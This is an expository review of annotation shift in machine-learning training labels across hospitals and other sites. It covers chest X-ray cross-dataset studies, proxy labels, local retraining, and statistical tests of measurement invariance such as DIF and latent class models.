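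The reversed result for "infiltration" between the NIH and PadChest is an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that images with the label tended to score lower than images without it. A difference in thresholds alone can't cause this, because it leaves the AUROC at 1 in the two-hospital example. Either radiologists at the two hospitals used "infiltration" for different findings, or the models relied on something else in the images that was related to the label in opposite ways.

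The 10% F1 score for pneumonia shows that the two labels compared were not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that two groups of radiologists looked for pneumonia and disagreed. The score compares the NIH's automatic labels with those from the Kaggle competition, for which radiologists had marked lung opacity, a shadow that can have many causes. Cohen and colleagues entered this one label under both "lung opacity" and "pneumonia". The Kaggle label was also far more common, at 32% of images in its collection, while the NIH's pneumonia label was positive for about 0.5% of the NIH images in the study. Unequal frequencies limit the F1 score. If 5% of a set of images had one label and 32% had the other, the score could not exceed 27%, even if every image with the rarer label also had the more common one.

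A model trained on all the collections together did better than almost all the others. To check whether it had learned something general, the team trained models on every collection except the one used for testing, and concluded that the combined model owed its advantage to training images from the same source as the test images. The pooled formula would predict this if a model can tell which source an image came from, because it can learn a site's rule only from that site's labels. But local training images also help a model adapt to a hospital's scanners and patients, so the result would be much the same if every label had the same meaning. Cohen and colleagues advised against retraining models on local data, advice that others dispute.

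In their last experiment, they trained a network with 90 separate outputs, one for each combination of five datasets and 18 labels. The network turned each image into 1,024 numbers, and each output combined these numbers using its own list of weights. If the outputs for "NIH mass" and "PadChest mass" had identical weights, they would give the same prediction for every image. In ordinary training, the weights for the same label generally differed a great deal between datasets. The team then added a regularisation penalty for the distance between lists with the same label name, which pushed them together as the network learned to predict. The lists for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still did not merge.

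Cohen and colleagues took this as a sign that the same image features had to lead to different predictions in different datasets. However, different weights could also compensate for differences between scanners, and whether two lists merge depends on the strength of the penalty. Infiltration transferred worst between collections, but they did not name it among the labels that failed to merge. If differences in meaning caused both results, we would expect the same labels to be affected in both.

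The team doubted that labelling software was to blame, because two programs that labelled the same Boston reports disagreed on at most 0.6% of yes-or-no answers for any finding. They disagreed most on fractures, which are rare. One program marked 972 fractures and the other 696, so the choice of software could still matter a good deal for some labels.

### Images or labels?

The main weakness of the 2020 study is that moving from one collection to another changed the patients, the scanners and the labels at the same time. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, by Viviano, Simpson, Cohen and colleagues (2019), shows that a reversed result can occur even if the labels keep their meaning. A network was trained to tell whether artificial images contained one cross or two. Each image also had a box in a bottom corner, on the left for one cross and on the right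 for two. In the test images the boxes swapped sides, and an ordinary network's AUROC fell to about 0 because it had learned the position of the box. Hospital images rarely contain such a perfect false clue, but a weaker one might still reverse a model's results on a difficult label such as infiltration.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the cross-testing with the same four collections and seven types of network. They left out "infiltration" as too ambiguous and kept six labels, including "no finding". Performance still fell sharply on new collections. They attributed this mainly to differences in images and patients, but two radiologists who checked a sample of the labels also disagreed with many of them.

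The results give some support to the image explanation. The same software labeled the Boston and Stanford collections, yet networks trained on Boston's images scored only 0.50 to 0.58 on Stanford's. PadChest's labels came from Spanish reports and a different method, but networks trained on them scored 0.81 to 0.83 on the NIH images. Differences in reporting could still matter, since radiologists in Boston and Stanford may write reports differently even though the labeling software is the same.

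The type of network also made a difference. After training on data from Boston, one network scored 0.86 on PadChest and a similar one scored 0.49. Both had the same training and test labels, so the labels alone can't explain the gap. The team trained each network only once, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers need to keep the images fixed. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, did this with 650 X-rays from Cambridge, England, and 735 from the Boston collection. For the Cambridge set, two radiologists labelled the X-rays without seeing the reports, and separately labelled the reports without seeing the X-rays. The team then tested the same models, including several from the software library that Cohen's team released, against both sets of labels. The AUROCs and the ranking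 of the models both changed substantially. For some findings, the model that scored best against one set of labels failed against the other.

This shows that labels alone can make a model look good or bad. It doesn't show how much of the drop in performance between hospitals comes from labels, because labels from images and from reports may differ more than two hospitals' reports do. The radiologist who wrote a report usually knew the patient's history, while the radiologists labelling the X-rays did not.

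In *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline suspected cancers on prostate scans from three sites. An ordinary network had Dice scores of 38.6%, 27.5% and 33.5% at the three sites when its training data included the test site, and 25.5%, 24.7% and 31.2% when it did not. The team attributed the fall largely to differences in how the sites drew outlines.

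A version of the network that allowed for differences in outlining style raised the lower scores to 28.1%, 27.9% and 32.7%. At the first site, this recovered only about a fifth of the 13-point loss. Differences in the images may explain much of the rest, but the correction may also have been incomplete. Since the test outlines also followed the local style, even a network that found every cancer perfectly would have lost points.

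### Do models use traces of the site?

A neural network can identify the source of a chest X-ray with high accuracy. Rafferty and Rajan trained one to name the collection an image came from, and it had an overall F1 score of 0.993, although there were only four collections and some images had text printed on them. A network can also learn features that identify the source without being trained to do so. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained a network on NIH and Stanford images without disease or site labels. A linear classifier could then use the network's internal features to tell the two sources apart with 98.9% accuracy. Training designed to hide the source lowered this only to 85.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

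A model could have this information and not use it. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found signs that disease models do use it. They trained models to detect a disease using one hospital's X-rays, then added a second hospital's, and tested on patients from both. They divided the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease label at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's X-rays lowered the accuracy in the worst group in 47 of 108 cases.

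If a model relies on which hospital a case came from, it will tend to predict disease where the label is common and no disease where it is rare. Its accuracy should therefore rise for positive cases at hospitals where the label is common and for negative cases at hospitals where it is rare, and fall for the other two groups. Compton and colleagues saw this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. The extra data often made pneumonia models worse but almost always improved models for an enlarged heart. The team suggests that a network relies more on the hospital when the disease is hard to see. Doctors may also label those diseases least consistently.

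The pattern doesn't show that the models had learned different labelling rules. The pneumonia label was positive in 6.8% of the Boston images and 1.3% of the NIH images, and a model can use that gap to predict labels whether Boston had more pneumonia or recorded it more readily. In the pooled formula, both kinds of difference change $P(Y \mid x, s)$, so training rewards learning either.

Nichyporuk and colleagues came closer to testing whether a network can choose a labelling rule from a cue in the image. They took 1,000 patients from one trial and enlarged the lesion outlines for the roughly one third who had at least one lesion that lit up with a contrast dye. The scan therefore showed which style of outline was right, but the cue could be anywhere in the brain and as small as three voxels. An ordinary network mostly failed to use it. Its Dice score was 0.761 for patients with the cue and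 0.659 for those without, and it tended to draw enlarged outlines for everyone. A network with an extra component that summarised the whole image scored 0.775 for patients with the cue and 0.762 for those without, so it had largely learned when to use each style. The traces a scanner leaves usually cover the whole image and are much easier to detect than three voxels, so an ordinary network may be able to use them without the extra component.

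## Is the fault in the labels or in the objective?

Some of the models described so far averaged the sites' labelling rules, and others picked a rule from a cue in the image. Both kinds reduced the loss that their developers had set, so training worked as it should. If the results are still not what a hospital wants, part of the fault may lie in the objective, the quantity that training minimises.

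1. Training rewards a model for agreeing with the recorded labels.
2. Labels with the same name record different things at different sites.
3. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts a mixture of those things, or a different one at each site. Neither has to be what the developer had in mind.
4. Test labels from the same sites come from the same recording processes, so a good test score shows only that the model predicts the same mixture for new cases.

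In symbols, let $\ell$ be the penalty for one prediction. The developer would like the model $f$ to have a low average penalty measured against the construct,

$$L_C(f) = E[\ell(f(X), C)],$$

but training and testing both estimate the average penalty measured against the label,

$$L_Y(f) = E[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

More test cases make the estimate of $L_Y$ more precise, but estimating $L_C$ also requires an assumption about how $Y$ relates to $C$.

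The claim about test labels is too strong if it means that they can't reveal any trouble. For the model trained on pooled records from the two hospitals, 70% of them from B, a developer who calculated test error separately for each hospital would find 25.8% at A and none at B. That would show that something differs between the hospitals, but not which rule the developer should have wanted.

### How this differs from label noise

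Suppose instead that both hospitals used A's rule, and that clerks entered the wrong label for a random 7.7% of patients. Each patient would then have one correct label, and most of the labels recorded for similar patients would match it. With enough data, a model would learn A's rule exactly. It would still disagree with 7.7% of the test labels, because clerks make errors there too, but the model would be right in each of those cases.

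The model trained on the two hospitals' conflicting labels also disagrees with 7.7% of the pooled test labels, all of them for A's patients between the thresholds. It is right about every patient if the developer wanted B's definition of illness, but wrong about 25.8% of them if the developer wanted A's. Its test accuracy is 92.3% either way, the same as with the careless clerks.

Label noise doesn't always average out. In the German hospitals where codes caught only 34% of severe sepsis, most true cases had a negative label, so a model that predicted the most common label for such patients would miss them. If the hospitals had missed cases at random and made few false diagnoses, the model would still rank patients correctly, and dividing its probabilities by 0.34 would roughly correct them. But this correction depends on everyone agreeing which patients have severe sepsis.

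### Proxies for what people want to know

A proxy is a label that stands in for something else. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses "target variable bias" to mean any systematic difference between a proxy and the outcome that decision-makers care about. It lists five sources of this bias, including error in measuring the outcome, as when arrests stand in for offences.

The other four arise when an earlier decision affects the outcome, or affects whether anyone sees it. Treatment may prevent the death that a model is supposed to predict (intervention effects). Courts can observe a new arrest before trial only among the defendants they released (selective labels). Those defendants differ from those kept in jail (selection bias), and judges may have relied on information that is related to reoffending but missing from the data (confounding). Two courts could therefore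 record arrests in the same way and still produce labels that are not comparable, because one releases most defendants and the other jails most.

Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into two parts. A measurement model turns the available data into a stand-in for the target, and a prediction model learns to predict that stand-in. Anyone who uses arrest records as they are has already adopted a measurement model that treats arrest and offence as the same thing. Developers can check the prediction model on held-out data, but not the measurement model, because nobody has observed the target. The team reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with a model's help, and 66 treated the label as equivalent to the target. Treating them as equivalent is harmless in some tasks, such as counting jellybeans.

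They also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. In both invented counties, 40% of the people released reoffend. A model that predicted every arrest correctly would still flag 21.2% of those released in A and 11.2% in B, so better prediction can't remove that difference.

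*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a case in which the labels were accurate but the target was wrong. In the 1990s, Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help hospitals decide whom to admit. Its AUROC was 0.86. A second program learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. Doctors suggested that this was probably because hospitals gave pneumonia patients with asthma especially intensive care.

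The hospitals had counted the deaths correctly. But doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know who would be at risk if everyone received the same care, and no record contains that. Tal calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias. More data from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed it, because the hospitals would have kept treating asthma patients as before. People noticed it because one program's rules were readable and somebody asked the doctors about them.

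Tal suggests treating labels the way physicists treat atomic clocks. The definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can produce. More than a dozen of the world's best clocks approximate this ideal, and they tick at slightly different rates. Physicists estimate how far each clock departs from the definition instead of declaring one of them correct. For the two hospitals, this could mean defining illness independently of both, perhaps as the severity at which treatment starts to help, and then estimating how far each hospital's threshold is from that point.

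The comparison is limited because physicists already agree on what a second is and have good theories of what disturbs a clock. Tal accepts that patients, doctors and insurers may specify the same medical target differently, and recommends consulting all of them.

### How developers choose a label

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a later study led by the same researcher as *Ground(less) Truth*, looked at how such mismatches arise in practice. The researchers interviewed 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Designers of psychological tests normally define a concept first and then collect data to measure it. The interviewees instead mostly started from the data they had and adjusted the label until it seemed good enough. "Bricolage" is French for making do with the materials at hand.

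The interviewees wanted a label that was valid, easy to predict, simple, cheap and usable in other places. They were often strict about prediction and flexible about validity. One required an AUROC of 0.7 to go ahead with a project. Another, trying to predict complications of diabetes, began with cardiovascular disease but found it hard to predict and switched to a measure of kidney function. This was easier partly because the model's inputs included closely related measurements. The interviewee said they would have worried more about this overlap if the model had been for clinical use rather than for demonstrating a new method. Guerdan and colleagues call the gradual lowering of a requirement "standard erosion" and found signs of it in several projects.

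Others took more care. One worked with vets to revise its definitions of animal diseases 20 to 30 times, and accepted that about 10% of the labels would still be wrong. Another abandoned a model for coeliac disease after realising that only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results, but the model was meant for everyone who came to the clinic.

The researchers recruited these 15 people through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how common each practice is. They do show that a label can fail to capture what it is meant to before any clerk or rater makes a mistake. Wanting a label that works in many places may add to the risk, since a label that every site records under the same name is convenient even if its meaning varies. One interviewee compared how often a diagnosis code appeared with how common the disease should be. This check would have raised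 doubts about Toronto's 0.3% for kidney injury, but a code can have the right frequency and still mark the wrong patients.

### Models that predict equally well but measure different things

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes a check that doesn't depend on test scores. A developer trains several models in ways that shouldn't change what they measure, for instance with new data or different sensors, and compares their outputs for the same cases. The measurement is stable if, for any two such models $m_1$ and $m_2$,

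$$m_1(o, c) \approx m_2(o, c)$$

for every observation $o$ and every context $c$ in which the quantity keeps its meaning.

Her case study used two linear models to infer the air temperature from other sensors. Both models used the same two humidity readings, and each also used two chemical sensors that the other didn't. She trained both on the first 60% of the records, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%. Their mean squared errors were similar, at about 2 or less, which corresponds to a typical error of up to about 1.4 degrees. They were also about equally well calibrated and lost accuracy at similar rates when she added noise to the inputs. But the difference between their predictions varied systematically with the true temperature, from roughly −0.3 to +0.4 degrees over a range of about 15 to 30 degrees.

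This is weak evidence of a practical problem. The disagreement looks smaller than the models' own errors, and linear regression would produce some of it anyway. Regression pulls predictions towards the average, more strongly when the sensors are less informative, so the gap between two models will tend to change with the temperature. The study does show that models with similar test scores can differ systematically, but both models learned from the same temperature readings, so it doesn't involve labels with different meanings.

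Conflicting labels can produce much larger disagreements. If a developer treats the two hospitals' records as interchangeable and trains one model on each, both models will have perfect scores at their own hospital but give opposite answers for 25.8% of patients. Cohen and colleagues likewise found chest X-ray models that scored well on the same images but often disagreed about them. However, the check can also miss the problem, because two models trained on the pooled records would both give the patients between the thresholds a score of 0.7. The models would agree perfectly, even though nobody chose the mixture of labels that produced that score.

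Žliobaitė applies the requirement only where people treat a model's output as a measurement. She accepts that an unstable model may still be very good for prediction, ranking or supporting decisions.

### When the local label is the right one

A county planning its jail needs to know how many people the local police will arrest. A model that correctly predicted how many people reoffend would not give it that number. Here the label, arrest, is exactly what the county wants to predict, so the argument is no reason to object to a separate model for each county. It still applies to a single model trained on two counties without data on which county each person is from, because the model would predict an average that is wrong for both jails. The recidivism models from Kentucky and Broward County each did best where they were trained, which is consistent with this.

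Problems arise when someone uses the same number for another purpose. If a judge reads a forecast of arrests as the chance that a defendant will commit a crime, the difference between the counties matters again. Similarly, a hospital that wants to forecast its results on the SEP-1 quality measure needs SEP-1 labels, even if its doctors think another definition describes sepsis better.

A deeper objection is that some labels don't describe an independent fact that a site could get wrong. A court can't be wrong that someone is convicted, because its verdict makes it so. If people in two countries disagree about whether a joke is offensive, there may be no fact about which country is right. The same may be true of the two hospitals' thresholds for illness. If so, neither hospital's labels contain errors, and it makes little sense to correct them.

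This is a good reason not to blame the labels, but it strengthens the case against the objective. If both hospitals are right by their own standards, a pooled score of 0.7 matches neither standard. The developer has to choose whose standard to predict, or predict something both hospitals accept, such as severity, and let each apply its own threshold. Some constructs, probably including "harmful", don't separate so neatly into a fact and a cut-off. Conventions also don't have to be local, since laboratories all over the world use the same definition of a second.

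### Should hospitals retrain models on their own data?

Cohen and colleagues advised against adjusting a model to one hospital's data. They argued that the model would probably just learn that hospital's biases, which may not match what is in the images. They suggested showing doctors the outputs of several models instead, with information about where each came from.

In the two-hospital example, a model trained at A and moved to B disagrees with 25.8% of B's labels. After retraining on B's records, it disagrees with none. If A's definition is right, retraining has raised the share of patients the model gets wrong from 0 to 25.8%, even though its measured error has fallen to 0.

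Other researchers recommend local training. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) suggested that complex tasks, such as predictions from health records, would probably need some local training because hospitals differ in equipment, coding definitions and clinical practice. It also suggested that the problem might be less serious for classifying medical images, the task Cohen and colleagues studied. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) found that in intensive care, simple models trained only on local data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere.

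The review *Data heterogeneity and algorithmic bias in AI-based antimicrobial resistance prediction* (2026) also favours local models, partly because antibiotic resistance differs between regions. This doesn't really conflict with the chest X-ray team's advice. Which drugs work in a region depends on the bacteria there, and local data are a sensible way to learn that.

The best approach can differ even between two predictions for the same patient. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) took intensive-care models trained on MIMIC, a Boston database, and tested them on three other databases. For predicting discharge, models trained from scratch on local data scored 0.823, 0.716 and 0.759, while models that started from the Boston one scored 0.815, 0.698 and 0.734. The study recommended adapting the Boston model to predict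 deaths but training a new model to predict discharge. The gains are small but plausible, because the time of discharge depends on free beds and local policy as well as on the patient's health.

Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of localization*, found the opposite for kidney injury after heart surgery. They trained models on 43,926 operations at 23 hospitals and tested them on later operations. The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.770 for models trained at a single hospital. No hospital's own model was its best option, and five hospitals had too few cases to train one. About half of the improvement came from combining just four hospitals.

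That is strong evidence for pooling when a label has one meaning, because the study used the same stages of kidney injury everywhere. It provides little evidence about labels whose meanings differ. If the team had used diagnosis codes, which were much rarer in Toronto than at Stanford, pooling might have helped less. AUROC also can't detect a difference in thresholds, and Cao and colleagues did not check calibration at each hospital. They note that a pooled model may need recalibrating locally.

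A hospital can retrain a model on its own patients without adopting a local definition of the label. According to Dutta and colleagues, 78 healthcare organisations were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model by May 2025. Each trains it on its own records, but the label follows the Sepsis-3 definition. The model can therefore adapt to a hospital's patients and equipment without learning how that hospital assigns diagnosis codes. Some local practice still affects the label, because the definition depends partly on what doctors order.

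Much of the dispute comes from different assumptions about what the prediction is for. Cohen and colleagues assume that a model should report what is in the image, which doesn't depend on the hospital. Supporters of local models often want to forecast what will happen at a particular hospital, or assume that the hospital's labels are good enough. The table lists four purposes and the label each one needs.

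| What the user wants to know | Label needed | Do local labels help? |
|---|---|---|
| How many people will the police here arrest? | Local arrests | Yes |
| When will this patient leave this hospital? | Local discharge times | Yes |
| Does this X-ray show pneumonia? | A diagnosis by a standard that hospitals share | Only if they follow that standard |
| Who would die of pneumonia without extra care? | Deaths without extra care, which hospitals can't record for patients who received it | Not without further assumptions |

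Retraining would probably improve local test scores in all four cases. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026), a review, warns that strong local results may reflect patterns specific to one site, and recommends independent tests before other hospitals rely on them. For the pneumonia X-rays, such a test would need labels that follow the shared standard, since another hospital's usual labels might add a third definition.

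## Can measurement invariance be tested on a training label?

Before pooling labels from several hospitals, a developer would like to know whether the hospitals applied the same standard. Survey researchers have the same problem when they compare answers from different countries, and psychologists have developed tests for it. These tests can also work on training labels, but only if there are other measurements of the same construct, at least one of which works the same way at every site.

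### The definition and the usual tests

William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. A measurement is invariant if, among people with the same level of the construct, the chance of each result does not depend on which group they belong to. For sites, this means

$$P(Y \mid C, S) = P(Y \mid C).$$

Annotation shift is a failure of measurement invariance. Two hospitals can have very different rates of disease and still satisfy it. Meredith's definition covers every way of dividing people up, so a label that passes a comparison between hospitals could still fail one between wards.

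Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, review the usual tests, which need several measurements of one construct. In their example, a survey measures attitudes to immigration with three questions: whether the country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. The factor model for person $i$'s answer to question $j$ at site $s$ is

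$$Y_{jis} = \nu_{js} + \lambda_{js} C_{is} + \varepsilon_{jis}.$$

The intercept $\nu$ is the average answer among people whose construct level is 0. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises when the construct rises by one unit, and $\varepsilon$ is error. Researchers fit the model several times, each time requiring more of these numbers to be equal across groups.

| Level of invariance | What is equal across groups | What one can compare |
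|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions measure the same construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the construct relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Group averages too |

Suppose the loadings are equal, but a translation leads people in one country to answer one question half a point higher than people with the same attitude elsewhere. Researchers can still compare how attitudes change with age. However, the average answers to that question would suggest a difference in attitudes that doesn't exist.

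Researchers usually accept a level of invariance if the model fits almost as well as it did at the previous level. A common rule allows the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1, to fall by up to about 0.01. An older chi-squared test rejects invariance over even trivial differences in large samples, so it would be a poor choice for training sets with hundreds of thousands of labels. Full invariance is rare in survey data, so some researchers settle for partial invariance, in which at least two questions have equal loadings and intercepts across groups. Leitgöb and colleagues cite conflicting simulations on whether this is enough.

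### A test for yes/no labels

Most training labels are yes or no, and a straight line describes those badly. Psychologists who design exams have a suitable test, because they need to know whether a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. They call such a difference differential item functioning, or DIF. One way to look for it is a logistic regression:

$$\text{logit}\, P(Y=1) = a + b\,\theta + c\,\text{site} + d\,(\theta \times \text{site}).$$

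The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. $\theta$ is the person's level of the construct, measured by something other than the label, and "site" is 0 for hospital A and 1 for hospital B. If $c$ and $d$ are both zero, the label is invariant between the two hospitals.

A difference in thresholds appears in $c$. Labels in the two-hospital example switch abruptly from well to ill, which would make $b$ infinite, so this version uses a more gradual switch, with $a = 0$, $b = 4$, $c = 2.8$ and $d = 0$. A patient has a 50% chance of being labeled ill at a severity of 0 in A and −0.7 in B. At a severity of −0.35, the chance is 20% in A and 80% in B.

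The coefficient $d$ measures the difference between the hospitals in how closely the label tracks the construct. The gap in log-odds between them is $c + d\theta$, so it changes with severity when $d$ isn't zero. Suppose $c = 0$ and $d = -3$. At a severity of 1, 98% of patients get the label at A but only 73% at B. At −1, 2% get it at A and 27% at B. If severity is symmetric around 0 at both hospitals, each labels half of its patients ill, so comparing the rates would not reveal the difference.

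A developer with the records from Toronto and Stanford could run this test on kidney injury, with the diagnosis code as $Y$ and the child's creatinine level as $\theta$. A large $c$ would mean that Stanford records kidney injury more readily than Toronto does at the same creatinine level. The test would cover only children who had a blood test.

### Why one label is not enough

Suppose there is no separate measurement like creatinine. With prevalence $\pi$, the share of positive labels at a site is

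$$P(Y=1) = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi).$$

The developer observes the arrest rate but not the reoffending rate, the share of reoffenders arrested, or the share of everyone else arrested. In the invented county A, 40% of the people released reoffended, and police arrested 21.2% of all those released. The arrest rate would be the same if 21.2% had reoffended and police had arrested all of them and no one else, or if only 10% had reoffended and police had arrested all of them along with 12.4% of everyone else. A second site adds one more observed arrest rate and three more unknowns.

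Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found that the error rates of two imperfect tests can be estimated if people in two populations take both. Two yes/no tests have four possible combinations of results. The shares of people with each combination add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent numbers, or six in all. The six unknowns are a sensitivity and a specificity for each test and a prevalence for each population.

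The prevalences have to differ, since otherwise the second population would add no new information. Among people with the same true state, an error on one test must not make an error on the other more likely, a condition called conditional independence. We must also assume that the tests are better than chance, because swapping "ill" and "well" throughout gives a second solution that fits the data just as closely.

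Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer tine test. They used data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively. The match is reassuring, but those patients came from the sanatorium study, so it is little evidence about the tests' errors in the school district.

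There are six unknowns, rather than ten, only if each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), a paper in *Preventive Veterinary Medicine*, lists this among the method's basic assumptions. Anyone who uses the method to look for annotation shift between two sites has therefore already assumed there is none.

The assumption can fail without warning. In the invented example below, the label's sensitivity is 75% at site A and 50% at site B, while a second indicator works equally well at both.

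| | True value at A | True value at B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 40% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| Label's sensitivity | 75% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Label's specificity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second indicator's sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Second indicator's specificity | 100% | 100% | 92% | 92% |

The estimates look plausible and fit the data exactly. For example, they correctly imply that the label and the second indicator are both positive for 24% of people at A and 8% at B. But estimating the six unknowns uses all six numbers, so none are left to check the assumption against.

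### Three indicators at each site

A third indicator makes it possible to estimate each site separately. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the counts for one site:

| Yes/no indicators | Unknowns | Independent numbers observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

If the indicators' errors are independent, two indicators tend to agree only because both respond to the construct. Let $J$ be an indicator's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0 for a useless one. The covariance of indicators $j$ and $k$, a measure of how far they vary together, is then

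$$\text{Cov}(Y_j, Y_k) = \pi(1-\pi) J_j J_k.$$

With three indicators, the pattern of agreement among all three gives the prevalence. The covariances of the three pairs then give each indicator's $J$, and each indicator's positive rate separates its sensitivity from its specificity. A developer can do this at A and B and compare the results. In the invented case above, a suitable third indicator would let the developer recover the 75% and the 50%.

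The method needs many positive cases. Walter and Irwig applied it to three radiologists who each checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. They estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases, with standard errors between 11 and 17 percentage points. If two sites each had a sample like this one, a difference of less than about 30 points between their miss rates could easily be due to chance. Differences in false positives would be much easier to detect, because most of the men didn't have the thickening.

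Independent errors are also hard to find in hospital records. Suppose 40% of patients are ill, doctors write down the diagnosis for only half of them, and a coder and a computer program both take their labels from what the doctors wrote. A blood test detects 80% of the ill patients, and none of the three indicators gives a false positive. The coder and the program always agree because they miss the same patients, so the three-indicator method estimates that both are perfect and that only 20% of patients are ill. It also estimates the blood test's specificity at 80%, although the test is the most accurate of the three indicators and its true specificity is 100%.

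Walter and Irwig warn that errors are most likely to be positively correlated, which makes error rates look too low. Clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients, and borderline patients are difficult for everyone. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three tests and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. (A latent class model is one that treats the true state as a hidden category.)

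Four indicators leave six degrees of freedom, so one can check whether independence fits the data. But this check may have little power, and other problems can also cause a bad fit. According to the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that the estimates depend on how one assumes the errors are related, and that it is nearly impossible to tell from the data which assumption is right. In a follow-up, they found that the choice of assumption mattered much less if even a small percentage of cases had a definitive test.

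### Why the comparison needs an anchor

Suppose three doctors at hospital A each examine every patient and all follow A's threshold, while three doctors at B all follow B's. The three-indicator method would find that all six have perfect sensitivity and specificity, and would estimate the prevalence at 50% in A and 75.8% in B. The method can estimate each hospital's error rates, but at each hospital "ill" means whatever the local indicators have in common. Comparing the rates makes sense only if the hidden category is the same at both.

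The factor model has the same weakness. For any number $\delta$,

$$\nu_j + \lambda_j C = (\nu_j - \lambda_j \delta) + \lambda_j (C + \delta).$$

If we raise everyone's severity at B by $\delta$ and lower each intercept to match, the model predicts exactly the same data. For yes/no labels, the equivalent change is to make B's patients sicker and raise every threshold by the same amount. Adding more labels can't rule this out if all the labels could have shifted together.

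An anchor is an indicator that we assume works the same way at every site. Fixing its intercept and loading removes the freedom to choose $\delta$, so we can test the other indicators against it. Suppose a blood test is positive equally often at both hospitals, but doctors diagnose illness more often at B. If the blood test is the anchor, we conclude that B's doctors have a lower threshold. If the diagnosis is the anchor, we conclude that B has sicker patients and its laboratory has a higher threshold. Both accounts fit the data, so we need outside information to choose the anchor, such as knowing that one laboratory analysed all the samples.

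Some methods avoid choosing an anchor in advance. Alignment, which Leitgöb and colleagues describe, looks for the solution in which most indicators are invariant and a few differ a lot. This is reasonable if most indicators are invariant. But if B's doctors, nurses and coders all follow the same local rule, most indicators may have shifted, and the method could identify the blood test as the one that differs.

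Reviewing a random sample of charts at every site using the same written rule provides a stronger anchor. The German study of sepsis codes did this at ten hospitals. Reviewers still depend on what each hospital measured or wrote down, so the anchor may be weaker where charts are incomplete.

### Anchoring vignettes

Anchors can also come from anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people or situations that raters at every site label in the usual way. Since the cases are identical everywhere, differences in the labels can't come from differences between patients.

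Suppose doctors at A and B read vignettes about five patients whose severities are −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A's doctors call the last two ill, so their threshold is between −0.2 and 0.2. B's doctors call the last four ill, so theirs is between −1 and −0.6. Researchers could then approximately convert one hospital's labels into the other's, or at least tell the administrator that B's higher rate need not mean sicker patients. More vignettes between −1 and 0.2 would locate the thresholds more precisely.

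The method assumes that all raters understand the vignette as describing the same level of the construct, and that they treat it as they would a real case. A doctor may well be more careful with a test case than with a patient at the end of a long shift. Vignettes for doctors also don't cover the later step, when a coder reads the chart. A hospital could include that step by sending invented charts through its coding department.

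For raters who label jokes offensive, the joke is a poor vignette, because people in one country may take more offence at it. A better vignette would describe a listener's reaction, such as wincing and then forgetting about it, and ask whether that listener found the joke offensive. Raters in both countries would then be judging the same reaction. If they still answer differently, they are probably using the word "offensive" differently.

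### Why not use the model's own score?

Using a trained model's score as $\theta$ in the test for DIF would be a mistake, because the model was trained on the suspect label. This is true even though the score is free for every case, while creatinine tests, chart reviews and vignettes all cost money.

Suppose the model can infer which hospital each patient is in and has learned both hospitals' rules. Among patients with a score of 0.3, 30% have the label at A and 30% have it at B, because the model learned to predict the probability of the label at each hospital. The label rates also match at every other score, so $c$ and $d$ are zero in the regression however much the rules differ.

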